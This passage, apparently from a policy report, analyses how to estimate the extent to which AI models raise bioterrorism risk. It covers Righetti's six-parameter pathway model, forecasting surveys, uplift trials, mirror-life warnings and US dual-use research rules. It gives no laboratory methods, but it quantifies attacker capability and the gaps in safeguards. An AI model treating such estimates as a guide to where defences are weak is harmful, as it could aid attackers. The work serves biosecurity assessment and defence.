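The biologists did about as well as a 14-year-old magazine article. The comparison group had only two people, so the experiment can't show whether AI helped or hindered. Most participants who used Sonnet accepted its early answers, some of which were wrong, while Esvelt kept asking it to give examples and reconsider its answers. The model could evidently reason its way to most of the report's conclusions, but only when questioned by someone who already knew which answers to doubt. Esvelt accepts that his questions may have given the model some of what he knew.

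An hour is also very little time. The paper says in one place that most of the technical report's authors were sceptical at first, and in another that all 43 were. Many changed their minds only after a long investigation, and the twelve biologists might have done the same with more time. Another weakness is that the grades measure agreement with the report, and nobody has ever observed a mirror organism to check it against. If the report is wrong about something, a biologist who was right about it would have lost marks.

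Esvelt suggests using this kind of test as an early warning. Biologists who privately know of a hazard would check whether each new AI model can identify the hazard, at first when they question the model themselves and later when someone less informed does. Developers could then add safeguards before a model could reveal the hazard to people who knew nothing about it. But the experts would be hard to recruit, and each hazard works as a test only while it stays secret. Newer models may have been trained on the mirror-life warning, so a good answer might come from memory.

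The warning was a forecast about a class of hazard, with no specific attacker, motive or date, and it covered accidents as well as deliberate release. It required detailed causal work, mainly on how release leads to harm, which depends more on biology than on anyone's choices. The case therefore supports modelling that part of the pathway. It gives no evidence that anyone can predict what an attacker will choose. Nobody needed to predict this, because every route begins with someone creating the organism, and a decision not to create it closes all of them.

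The case also supports the completeness objection. A list of future threats written in 2019 would probably have omitted mirror bacteria, even though specialists were then proposing them for funding. We know about this hazard because somebody happened to look, so we can infer little from it about how many others remain unnoticed. The forecast may also go untested for decades, or forever if the restraint holds, so it can't count as proof that such forecasts are accurate.

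### When does a forecast change a decision?

The mirror-life warning was useful long before anyone could check it, because it changed what researchers did. Many forecasts about AI and biology may be harder to act on, because a better forecast won't help a government choose between measures if it has none. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) found in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* that researchers had done a lot of work to evaluate the risks but that practical steps to reduce them were underdeveloped.

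An invented example shows how good a forecast must be to matter. A government can afford one of two defences, which cost the same. The general defence halves the harm from any route. The targeted defence cuts the harm from route A by 90% and does nothing about other routes. Suppose that all routes would do equal harm, and let *p* be the probability that an attack, if it comes, uses route A. The targeted defence removes 0.9*p* of the expected harm and the general one removes 0.5, so the targeted defence is better only if

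0.9*p* > 0.5, which means *p* > 56% (approximately).

If a forecast raised *p* from 20% to 50%, the government should still buy the general defence. A smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would make the targeted defence the better choice, but only modestly, since it would remove 54% of the expected harm compared with 50% for the general defence.

Now suppose the government starts at 40% and can consult a forecaster before it buys. The forecaster answers "A" or "not A", and is equally accurate whichever is true.

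| Accuracy of the forecaster | Probability of A after the forecaster names it | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| No forecaster | – | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 61% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 66% |

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time does better than a coin toss but adds nothing here, because the government would buy the general defence whatever the forecaster said. At 70%, the forecast is worth about two percentage points. Only a very accurate forecaster makes a big difference, and attackers give forecasters few chances to demonstrate that accuracy.

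If attackers adapt, *p* must be even higher for the targeted defence to be better. Suppose a quarter of those who would have used route A respond by switching to a route the targeted defence does not cover. The targeted defence is then better only if *p* exceeds 74%. If more than about 44% of them would switch, the general defence is better even if everyone originally planned to use A.

Equal cost is a big assumption, though, and it favours the general defence. Suppose the government already has the general defence, *p* is only 20%, and nobody switches. Adding the targeted defence would remove a further 9% of the original harm. The general defence removed 50%, but if the targeted one cost a tenth as much, it would remove more harm per pound. A developer that already runs filters on an AI model may be able to cover one more well-understood stage quite cheaply. A pathway model can then be useful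 even if an attacker is unlikely to take that pathway.

### Defences that work without knowing the agent

Broad disease surveillance is an example of a general defence. An ordinary diagnostic test looks for a particular pathogen, so it can't find one that nobody suspects. In broad surveillance, laboratories read the genetic material in samples from sources such as sewage or patients with unexplained illnesses, and analysts look for anything unfamiliar or becoming more common. Doctors who report unusual clusters of illness can also raise the alarm before anyone knows the cause. None of this requires a list of agents, and it also helps with natural outbreaks, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes.

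Surveillance gives officials more time to respond to an outbreak. Suppose infections double every five days, and that ordinary testing would reveal an outbreak at 10,000 infections, while broad surveillance would reveal it at 1,000. A tenfold difference is about 3.3 doublings, so the warning comes about 17 days sooner. Those days are useful only if officials trust the signal and have a response ready. A system sensitive enough to detect faint signals will also raise false alarms, and after responding to several, officials may hesitate when an outbreak is real. Surveillance also can't prevent the infections that trigger it, and it offers little protection against toxins, which harm the people exposed but don't spread from person to person.

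Other general defences have different gaps. Masks and cleaner indoor air reduce the spread of many airborne diseases but do much less against diseases that spread through food or water. Even with vaccine technologies that manufacturers can adapt quickly, producing and distributing a new vaccine takes time. The invented defence that halved the harm from any route was therefore more effective than real ones are. Real defences work against many routes but not all, so a government choosing among them still needs a rough idea of how the harm would spread.

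AI developers also have general defences, including the identity checks and protection against theft that Chin lists. These work whichever pathogen a user has in mind, but they do nothing once a developer has released a model for anyone to download.

Mirror life would defeat many defences that seem general today. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), the web page introducing the strategy, warns that mirror bacteria could cause irreversible harm because existing immune defences and most medicines are suited to natural biology. In the full strategy, Kalra and colleagues therefore treat countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies" and focus on preventing the organism's creation. That policy does not depend on knowing who might release the organism or how, but nobody could have proposed it before someone recognised the hazard.

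## Can a pathway model turn AI test results into an estimate of risk?

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate how much more likely an epidemic becomes given a trial result, such as an AI model enabling another 10% of science graduates to complete some difficult laboratory work. His estimate covers only part of the total risk because he considered one misuse pathway, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. He chose this pathway because states and trained experts may not need AI's help, so AI could make the biggest difference to people who currently lack the skills.

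### Six numbers multiplied together

The model has six parameters:

- people: how many have the relevant education and enough money
- technical success: the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- operational success: the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles that a laboratory trial leaves out
- attempts: how many of these capable people would make a serious attempt in a given year
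- escalation: the chance that such an attempt leads to an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
- deaths: how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimated the first four separately for three groups. The bottom row of the table multiplies his central values.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
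| Technical success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yearly chance of an attempt by a capable person | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

The three groups add up to 0.79% a year, or about one attempt every 126 years. Righetti puts the chance of escalation at about 20% and the toll at 2.5 million deaths, which gives

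0.79% × 20% = 0.16% a year

0.16% × 2.5 million = 4,000 deaths a year.

The evidence for these numbers varies greatly in quality. Righetti could start from US degree statistics for the number of people and from the history of natural pandemics for the deaths. Even so, the death estimates depend heavily on the rarest and worst cases. Most of the estimates he compared put the average toll between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if one ignores the small chance of more than 100 million deaths.

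Technical success was harder to estimate because it depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti used a survey and case studies of terrorist plots, then compared the results with studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about a third of the people who put in a month's effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year.

The operational figures are easy to misread. Righetti's summary tables label them as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make 65% a failure rate. The body of his report uses them as success rates, and the arithmetic supports this. He finds 981,000 capable people in his scenario with more capable AI. Treating the figures as success rates gives about 1.1 million, while treating them as failure rates gives about 3.1 million. Reading them as failure rates would also more than double the estimated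 risk in that scenario.

A second inconsistency is harder to resolve. In the text, Righetti says he raised the operational success rate to 50% for people who could do the technical work, but the table gives 26% for both groups without PhDs. Using 50% in the same multiplication would raise the estimated risk in the AI scenario from 1.1% to about 2% a year.

### Why the medians do not multiply

Righetti gave each parameter a range. A computer then drew a value from each range and combined the values, repeating this 100,000 times. The median risk was 0.15% a year, and 90% of the results lay between 0.02% and 1.4%. The median for deaths was 2,000 a year, half of what you get by simply multiplying a single estimate for each parameter.

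One reason for the difference is that medians do not add up as averages do. Imagine two groups, each equally likely to make 1, 2 or 30 attempts over some long period. Each group's median is 2, and those medians sum to 4, but the median total is 31 because five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one 30.

The figure for deaths is also an average rather than a median. Righetti gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million and assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The median is about 1 million, but the tail raises the average to roughly 2.5 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is much closer to the simulation's 2,000.

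Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", a term that normally means an average, but the figure is a median. If his simulated results are also roughly lognormal, their average is about 9,000 deaths a year. A health ministry comparing this danger with other causes of death would need the average, because the median would make the danger look several times smaller.

### What happens when AI crosses a threshold

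Righetti next supposed that AI had crossed two capability thresholds and that nobody had added safeguards. AI crosses the first if, in a trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete the technical work within three months. It crosses the second if a panel of security specialists rates novices' AI-assisted operational work as "satisfactory".

In this scenario, the median risk rises to 1.0% a year, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The median for deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely than biology PhDs to make an attempt.

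The trial result accounts for only part of the increase. Righetti also assumed that AI would help the other two groups, and that people without PhDs would be twice as willing to try if they thought they were more likely to succeed. The table adds these changes one at a time, using his central values.

| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Technical success of science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
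| Technical success also rises from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for other people | 0.68% |
| Science graduates and other people also become twice as willing to try | 1.13% |

About a third of the increase comes from what the trial would measure, though the exact share depends on the order of the changes. But the biggest step in the table comes from a judgement about motivation, which no test of an AI model can check.

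Crossing the operational threshold doesn't change any of the model's numbers. When the technical work gets easier, less exceptional people complete it, and they would probably do worse at the steps that follow. Righetti assumes that AI's help would roughly cancel this effect.

The step from the trial to the model is also uncertain. Participants in the trial would work for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers would last that long. If those who gave up earlier gained nothing from AI, a 10-point rise in the trial would correspond to a rise of only about 3 points among real attackers. But AI might also encourage people to persist.

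Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without the AI advances and 0.6% with them. GovAI's web page introducing the model, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents these figures as Righetti's own result, but in the full report they are the reviewers' medians.

The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it may appear. They had read a draft of his reasoning and entered their estimates in his model, so his numbers probably influenced theirs. Righetti acknowledges that giving them more information risked anchoring them. The reviewers also disagreed with each other much more than the medians suggest, and for some parameters their 90% ranges did not overlap.

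### Asking for the total risk directly

Another method is to ask people for the overall risk, without building a chain of stages, and then ask how a test result would change their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its July 2025 survey, which also asked when AI would match virologists. The specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026.

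Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The fivefold rise in estimated risk, from 0.3% to 1.5%, combines the danger of this one ability with the expectation that other abilities will probably follow. Respondents weren't asked to separate the two. Most of them expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Someone told to assume that it had happened by early 2026 would reasonably infer that AI was advancing faster in general, and would raise their estimate for that reason too.

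A later survey also gives reason to doubt the 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters a similar question after AI had matched the virologists, the median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The two surveys involved different groups, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But if the 1.5% had reliably predicted what experts would believe once AI passed the test, the later median should have been much higher.

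The institute's summary charts show the uncertainty in the median, which is much narrower than the spread of individual opinion. Righetti, who used the same survey to estimate his parameters, gives some idea of that spread. Answers about how many science graduates would make an attempt ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million a year. On escalation, both specialists and superforecasters split into two clusters, so a median could fall between the two views people held.

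The survey also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to complete the technical work of making a virus, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25%. With a package of safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about 90% of the added risk. The package had three parts:

- the developers of the most advanced AI models would keep them private instead of letting people download them
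- those developers would protect their models against users who try to get round the safeguards
- the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders

This estimate assumes that governments and companies adopt the measures, and it depends heavily on how well the measures work. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty. The trial used models from around mid-2025, and participants who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one. Even so, forecasters who assumed that such safeguards would usually hold may have overestimated what that part of the package would achieve.

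### How errors grow from stage to stage

A forecaster who gives a single total can hide a mistake inside it, while a model with many stages can magnify one. Suppose an invented project has five equally hard steps, and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1% (approximately).

Small errors at each step can produce a large error in the overall estimate. An analyst who guessed 50% for each step when the true chance was 40% would put overall success at 3%, three times too high. The same multiplication explains how modest help from AI could have a large effect. If AI raised the chance at every step from 40% to 64%, overall success would rise from 1% to 11%, the same increase as in Righetti's scenario. If it helped equally with four steps but left the fifth at 40%, overall success would reach only about 7%.

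Errors in different stages can partly cancel, so the result also depends on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. The next table shows how wide the range for the product becomes if each estimate has a 90% range that runs from a third of its central value to three times that value. It again uses the lognormal assumption.

| Estimates multiplied together | If the errors are independent | If all are too high or all too low |
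|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times higher or lower | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 times | 9 times |
| 4 | 9 times | 81 times |
| 6 | 15 times | 729 times |

Real errors probably fall between the two columns. Someone who overrates novices in the laboratory may overrate them elsewhere too. The typical 90% range among Righetti's reviewers spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the yearly risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

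Several reviewers pointed out to Righetti that someone who succeeds at one stage is also more likely to succeed at the next. In response, he used his judgement to raise his estimate of operational success, but left out a formal correlation to keep the model simple. As a result, readers can't see how strong a link he assumed, and the gap between 50% in the text and 26% in the table makes it even harder to work out.

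Jackson and colleagues describe a more formal option, the Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability at each stage can depend on earlier events or on the kind of person involved. Analysts could use it to state explicitly how technical and operational success are linked, and revise that link when new evidence arrived. But each dependence requires more estimates. If a stage depends on three yes-or-no factors, experts must supply eight probabilities instead of one, and Jackson and colleagues note that reliable estimates are already hard to get from specialists.

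Technical success may also affect willingness, since people are more likely to try something they expect to succeed at. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' chance of technical success to 10% alone leaves the median toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million alone leaves it below 33,000. Doing both raises it above 100,000. An assessment that treats ability and motivation as separate could therefore miss most of the risk if AI increases both.

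### Estimating how many people would try

The attempt rate is the weakest part of the model. Righetti approached it in several ways, and the results for science graduates differ enormously.

| Method | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past cases of people who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could | about 0.01 |
| Comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents | about 0.1 |
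| Number of people with certain extreme beliefs, and the share who act on them | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of specialists and superforecasters | at most 0.01 to 100 |
| Righetti's estimate | 0.03 (90% range 0.003 to 0.3) |

The first figure rests on about two cases in 30 years. Chance could reasonably produce that count if the true average were anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.3 cases per 30 years. The figure also depends on a judgment that these two people would have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to, which nobody can confirm.

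Public records may miss attempts that the police stopped or the attackers abandoned. For one toxin, some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people in the United States with hostile intent was more than 30 times what the public incidents suggest. Government agencies with secret records might narrow the range somewhat. But the rate of attempts can change, because terrorism tends to come in waves and people copy attacks they have heard about. Because the model uses fixed rates, it also doesn't account for attackers who adapt to new defences.

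Better tests of AI models would remove only some of this uncertainty. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI makes a difference. Under Righetti's ranges, the yearly risk from this group could be about 20 times higher or lower than the central value. If a perfect experiment established exactly how many PhDs were capable, the risk could still be about 11 times higher or lower, almost entirely because we don't know how many would try. Knowing exactly how many would try would instead reduce the factor to between six and seven.

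### From computer tasks to laboratory work

Even an estimate of technical success alone depends on which test the assessor uses. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues seems to show a very large effect. It had 57 participants and eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten participants without a science background switched between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one task under one condition.

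AI increased accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%.

AI did not improve scores on one task, a long virology problem on which novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%. The researchers had given all participants the main scientific paper they needed. They suggest that this removed much of AI's advantage, because participants had to read the right source rather than find it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain.

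The novices were often wrong without knowing it. When those with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. For participants with only the internet, the figure was about 35%. A confident mistake on a test affects one question, but in a long project it could waste weeks of work, and every later step may depend on it.

An assessor could put the result into Righetti's model. Multiplying the odds of technical success by 4.16 raises science graduates' chance of success from 1% to about 4%, and the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.25%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced a pooled estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4, which would raise the yearly risk only to 0.17%. The increase in risk based on the computer tasks is more than seven times as large, although both trials compared novices with and without AI models from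 around the same time.

The laboratory result is closer to the quantity in the model, but it is much less precise, and the trial covered only some of the work. Zhang and colleagues describe the step from their tasks to physical laboratories as an urgent open question. Participants with AI in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some practical skills better than text does. If so, this may partly explain the gap between the two kinds of test, and the gap could narrow as AI becomes better at working with video. A conversion factor between the two that was right in 2025 might then soon be wrong.

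### Cybercrime offers more data

Analysts have much more data on cybercrime than on biological attacks, because cyberattacks happen constantly and cause losses that companies and researchers can count. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, has tried a similar method for cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack using the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated the risk without AI from threat reports, past cases and expert review.

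To add AI's effect, the researchers needed to connect scores on two cybersecurity tests to the numbers in the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the relationship between AI's abilities and risk is too complex for a direct formula. The researchers therefore asked experts what each level of test performance would mean for attackers. For one kind of attack, nine specialists answered using the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then revise. A simulation combined the answers into a range for the total damage.

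Murray and colleagues also used AI models to simulate experts, which made it practical to cover all nine kinds of attack. The simulated experts' probability estimates closely followed the specialists', but they often gave lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans. That could make a pathway model's results look more precise without any new evidence, especially in biology, where there are hardly any incidents to check the results against.

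Based on the models, the AI of the time seemed to have already raised the risk from seven of the nine kinds of attack, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Incident records helped them estimate the risk without AI, but they relied on judgement to estimate AI's contribution, as in biology. The main advantage of modelling cyber risk is that this judgement can be tested. If a model predicts that AI will double a common kind of attack within a year, analysts can count the attacks. They would learn almost nothing about the accuracy of a biological model from a year without a catastrophe.

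### Using the numbers without trusting them

Righetti's model is available online, and anyone can replace his values with their own to find out which stage causes a disagreement. If two specialists disagree only about how many people would try, another laboratory trial is unlikely to resolve it.

Comparisons between scenarios are also more reliable than the estimates themselves, because the scenarios share most of the same unknowns. If the chance of escalation were 2% instead of 20%, both risks would be ten times lower, and the AI scenario would still be about seven times as dangerous. The AI advances therefore raise the risk in the model even though the ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% without them and 0.15% to 13% with them, overlap a great deal. The ratio between the two risks does depend on anything that changes between the scenarios. It falls to about four without the assumption that AI makes people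 more willing to try.

Some policy choices are clear despite this uncertainty. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of preventing a death. On his central estimate, a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed half of the added risk would be worth about $50 billion a year. His 90% range for the added risk is 0.1 to 10 percentage points, with a central value of about 1. Even at the bottom of that range, the safeguard would be worth about $5 billion a year.

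A safeguard that had the same effect but cost $20 billion a year would be worth the money at the central estimate but not at the bottom of the range. To decide whether to adopt it, a government would need a better estimate of how many people would try, which further testing of the AI model would not provide.

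## Can assessments start from capabilities and large-scale harm instead of named agents?

Righetti was least certain about the number of people who would try to start an epidemic. An assessment doesn't need that number if it covers only what an AI model makes possible and how much harm could follow. Pannu and colleagues, including Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed this approach in the 2025 paper that cites the Lemon–Relman committee to argue against predicting exactly how attackers will misuse biology.

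Their paper is mainly about biological AI models, which developers train on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Many of these models produce designs instead of text. When the paper came out, nobody independent of the developers had published a biosecurity assessment of any such model. Much of the argument also applies to chatbots.

### From a harm back to a test

The proposal starts from the large-scale harm to the public that it seeks to prevent, above all an outbreak that could become a pandemic, and includes comparable disasters among animals or plants. In a 2024 version of the paper, Pannu and colleagues criticised assessors for asking whether an AI model helps someone plan an attack with a biological weapon. They considered that question ambiguous, too narrow, and hard to apply to models that don't work in text. They wanted to know whether a model makes a high-consequence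 harm more likely, regardless of intent, so their approach covers accidents as well as attacks.

The assessor then identifies broad capabilities that could contribute to the harm. Pannu and colleagues took their categories from US policy on dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious public harm. Each category describes a dangerous change in what any organism can do, and they added examples of how AI might help bring it about. Most of these examples were things to watch for, because AI had fully achieved only one of them by then.

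Each capability then needs a test that suits the type of model. A chatbot can answer written questions, but a model that outputs genetic sequences needs a computational task. Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to standardise these tests and keep them independent of any particular pathogen. They add that biosecurity specialists would also learn a great deal if nearly all biological models turned out to lack the capabilities.

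Before the results come in, developers also need capability thresholds and a plan for what to do if a model reaches one. A developer might leave some data out of training, limit access to approved users, or submit the model for government review. Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose these measures before they train the model. A company that waits for the results will already have paid for a finished model, which gives it a strong reason to decide the results are acceptable.

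Assessments that start from capabilities and large-scale harm don't have to predict who will attack or with which agent, but they still need a rough forecast of the stages that lead from a capability to a pandemic.

### Why pandemics come first

In 2024 Pannu and colleagues wrote that testing AI models for any possible contribution to a biological accident or misdeed would be an "infeasibly large" challenge. They also thought that the security gained would not justify the loss of scientific knowledge. In the published paper they softened the description to a "significant challenge", but still concluded that testing should begin with the worst harms. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) gave the US AI Safety Institute the same advice, on the grounds that developers and evaluators have limited resources.

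They choose pandemics because a transmissible pathogen keeps spreading after its release. A toxin, or a pathogen that doesn't pass between people, may kill many of the people exposed to it, but no one else. A pandemic also strains hospitals and can force governments to adopt containment measures that cause further harm.

Some invented numbers show how robust this priority is. If each year brings a 10% chance of a small attack that kills 20 people, the expected toll is two deaths a year. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would have the same expected toll with a yearly chance of only 1 in 5 million. Righetti's central estimate for his single pathway was 4,000 deaths a year. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the pandemic's expected toll would be four deaths a year, twice that of the small attack.

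An assessment that starts from large-scale harm can miss small attacks and accidents, which are more likely. A model that fails every pandemic-related test could still help someone carry out a simpler attack. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to common, less serious events. They don't discuss how this makes risk estimates harder to check. Only small incidents happen often enough for assessors to measure their frequency, so an assessor who ignores them gives up the best chance of checking an estimate against experience.

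### Lists and categories in American research rules

The dispute over lists is older than AI risk assessment, and the US government has tried several combinations of lists and categories. Under the select agent rules, anyone who wants to keep a listed pathogen or toxin must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink instead described seven kinds of experiment that deserved review.

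The US government's 2012 policy on dual-use research applied only to research that involved one of 15 listed agents and might also produce one of seven listed effects. Requiring both conditions kept the number of reviews small, but it excluded experiments that might produce the same effects in unlisted organisms.

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, the 2018 National Academies report whose catalogue of barriers Pannu and colleagues used, offered a way to rank categories. Its authors asked four things about each capability:

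- how easy the technology is to use
- how well the result would work as a weapon
- what expertise and resources someone would need
- how well society could prevent, recognise and respond to an attack

They applied these questions to about a dozen capabilities and ranked them by relative concern, using expert judgement rather than probabilities. They ranked concern rather than risk because they had no intelligence on who might want to attempt any of this. The report also identified the most important barriers and the developments that might lower them, which made the assessment easy to revise. But a relative ranking, like the Department of Homeland Security's chart, can hide a change in the total danger, for instance if AI lowered every barrier by a similar amount.

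In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that merged oversight of dual-use research and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Its lower tier still relied on listed agents. The upper tier, which received the closest scrutiny, covered experiments that could give a pathogen dangerous pandemic potential, regardless of the starting pathogen. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review than before, but fewer than under an earlier proposal.

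Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus. He told the *New York Times* that it was much clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In testimony to a Senate committee that July, Wolinetz (2024) said oversight needs to be flexible because policy seldom moves as quickly as science.

### What happened to the 2024 policy?

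Universities had prepared to apply the new policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Several experts told *Science* that the wording was vague and too broad and could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

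The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had to act before any replacement existed. In June 2025 it announced that it would end support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. It would not consider requests for exceptions.

The deadline for the replacement passed in early September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told the magazine Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason to miss it. The new policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It describes a shift from a list-based approach to a "risk-based approach" (United States Government, 2026).

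The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven dangerous outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might lead to such an outcome must go to a new independent board. The policy's definition of a biological agent covers almost any microorganism that can cause harm.

| US rule | What brings research under it |
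|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent |
| 2012 dual-use policy | A listed agent and one of seven effects |
| 2024 policy, lower tier | A listed agent and one of a set of effects |
| 2024 policy, upper tier | Potential to cause a pandemic, whatever the starting pathogen |
| 2026 policy | One of seven outcomes and serious consequences, whatever the agent |

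In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson traces most of the seven categories to the Fink committee's 2004 report. These have lasted 22 years, whereas the Lemon–Relman committee expected a list of future threats to last only months. Wain-Hobson also welcomes the review of borderline research, because no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences will produce.

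Mirror life illustrates his point, since no list of existing agents could include an organism that nobody has made. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms under one of the seven categories. But even a broad category sometimes needs a named example to be clear. The drafters added a footnote saying that the category covers mirror organisms, presumably because they weren't sure readers would otherwise see that it did.

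The policy was not yet fully in force in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, keeps flagged research on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gave agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, but another gives them until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes updated in November, still listed the policy as a future change and described the flagged research as paused.

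### Where lists work better

The 2026 policy left the agent lists in the select agent rules and export controls in force. Officials must also draw up a new list of foreign institutions and people "of concern" and review it every year. Governments usually use lists when they want to ban something and punish violators.

Listing agents by name is fairer, because a scientist who could go to prison for keeping a sample needs to know beforehand whether the law covers it, and a name makes that clearer than a phrase such as "serious consequences". It is also more consistent, because two inspectors with the same list will nearly always reach the same conclusion. Pannu and colleagues grant that lists create "bright lines" that are easy to follow, and they would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms.

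Lists also suit decisions that people or computers have to make quickly and in large numbers. By July 2027, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. A supplier can't convene a panel to discuss the potential consequences of every order, but it can compare each order with a database of known sequences, which somebody has to keep up to date.

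These advantages mostly disappear when the goal is to control an AI model's abilities. Unlike a pathogen, which is stored in a particular place, skill at fixing failed experiments applies to many organisms, most of them harmless. A chatbot could also pass a list-based test without losing any knowledge of biology. If it were trained to refuse any question that mentions one of 20 names, it would do very well on a test built around those names.

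A rule can cover both named agents and capabilities. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restrictions on American investment in some foreign biotechnology. The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* explains that they would cover work with certain agents already under export control and with novel agents capable of similar effects. The list of controlled agents is clear, and the second category covers agents the list misses, though investors would still have to judge what counts as "similar".

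### Do categories catch too much?

Scientists' reactions to the 2026 policy show what can go wrong when rules rely on categories. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 rules for being specific, thought officials could apply the new ones in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who believes the government intends to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The microbiologists' society ASM warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

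The earlier pause supports some of these complaints. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. They also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. A reviewer focused on pandemics would probably have started with other work.

Any broad category will include more harmless work than dangerous work, because dangerous work is rare. For example, in a hypothetical set of 10,000 research projects, 20 might be dangerous.

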